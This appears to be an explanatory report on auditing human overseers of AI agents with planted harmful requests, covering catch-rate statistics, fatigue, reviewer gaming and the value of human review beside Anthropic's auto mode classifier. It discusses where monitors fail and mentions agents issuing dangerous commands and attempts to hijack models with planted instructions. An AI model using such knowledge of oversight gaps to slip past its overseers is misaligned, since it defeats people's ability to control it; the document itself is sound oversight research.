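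Practice without AI might keep programmers good at programming without teaching them when this agent is wrong. To learn this, they need to find out how their decisions turned out. Berger and colleagues compared earlier studies, and their results suggest, but don't prove, that such feedback helps. In three studies with detailed enough data, they found that people learned over time to follow a better-performing AI only if useful signals were available.

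An overseer of agents rarely gets such signals, but planted errors could supply them. If an overseer approves a planted command, the software can block it, show what the command would have done and point out which part of the request revealed the problem. This would also measure how well the overseer catches errors.

### Measuring an overseer with planted errors

A planted error is a harmful request that an organisation mixes in with real ones. Software prevents the request from taking effect if the overseer approves it. Because the organisation knows how many it planted, it can calculate the catch rate instead of guessing from approvals.

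Suppose an overseer catches 4 of 30. The observed catch rate is 13%, but a few lucky or unlucky days could change it considerably. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If the overseer catches a share *p* of *n* planted errors, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

If an overseer catches 4 of 30 planted errors in an audit, the confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 5% to 30%. The overseer could be missing nearly everything or stopping almost a third of harmful requests. With 40 caught out of 300, the rate is the same but the interval narrows to between 10% and 18%. Both estimates assume that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

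Repeated audits can reveal a decline in an overseer's performance, which approval rates can't do by themselves. An overseer may refuse fewer requests because the agent has improved, but a better agent can't explain why the overseer catches fewer planted errors of the same difficulty. Auditors should plant the errors at random times so they can separate tiredness from slower changes. A catch rate that starts high each day and falls by the afternoon suggests that shorter shifts would help. If the morning rate also falls from month to month, the overseer may have lost skill or come to trust the agent too much, and a break probably won't fix that.

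Small audits measure a change in an overseer's catch rate even less reliably than they measure the rate itself. If an overseer catches 5 of 30 planted errors in January and 2 of 30 in June, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 40% of the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%, like the one among Anthropic's testers, each audit would need roughly 100 planted errors. An overseer who reviews 200 requests a day, one in 100 of them planted, would need ten working weeks to complete one such audit.

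An employer could plant more errors, but the overseer would expect them and real work would slow down. Pooling results across a team of ten would produce 100 results in a week. It would also give managers less reason to keep individual scores, though it could hide one person who approves everything.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. People who fear for their jobs may then aim to raise their scores, which would make the scores less reliable, as Goodhart's law predicts. They might learn what planted requests usually look like, warn each other, or refuse anything odd. Auditors can detect excessive refusals by also counting how many harmless requests people refuse. It is harder to detect when people have learned to recognise planted requests, because the score would rise while the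 catch rate for real harm stayed the same or fell.

The inventory also includes indirect signs, such as faster reviews with an unchanged approval rate, or reviews that take no longer when requests become more complex. These signs can be collected for every request without deceiving reviewers. But reviewers can easily game them by leaving a request open for a minute before clicking, and experienced reviewers may read faster. The signs seem more useful for deciding when to run an audit than for replacing one.

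Better oversight also takes time. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took twice as long with the consequence screen as with an ordinary prompt. Someone with 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes reviewing them instead of 27. Few employers would accept this for routine commands, which is another reason to reserve such screens for the actions that could do the most damage.

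### Whether automated checks make people unnecessary

If software catches more than people do, and without fatigue, why spend money on improving human oversight? The results for auto mode are strong. It outperformed the paid testers and let through none of an outside firm's 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models with planted instructions. In the tests with Apollo Research, it missed 7% of attacks after the improvements.

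Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on), because auto mode relies on classifiers and so doesn't eliminate risk. That is a sensible reason to add another check, but it doesn't show that a person clicking "approve" is a good one. In the company's own experiment, people caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

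Suppose one production change in 100 would do $100,000 of damage, and auto mode misses 11% of the harmful ones. The expected remaining damage is $110 per change. A reviewer who caught 5% of what auto mode missed would save $5.50 per change, which wouldn't pay for a few minutes of an engineer's time. A reviewer who caught half would save $55.

The advice therefore makes sense if reviewing by hand means checking a few changes slowly against the user's instructions and an independent record of what the agent did, but much less if it means going back to a prompt for every command. No trial described here has compared such a review with auto mode alone on serious production changes, so the $55 figure is still untested.
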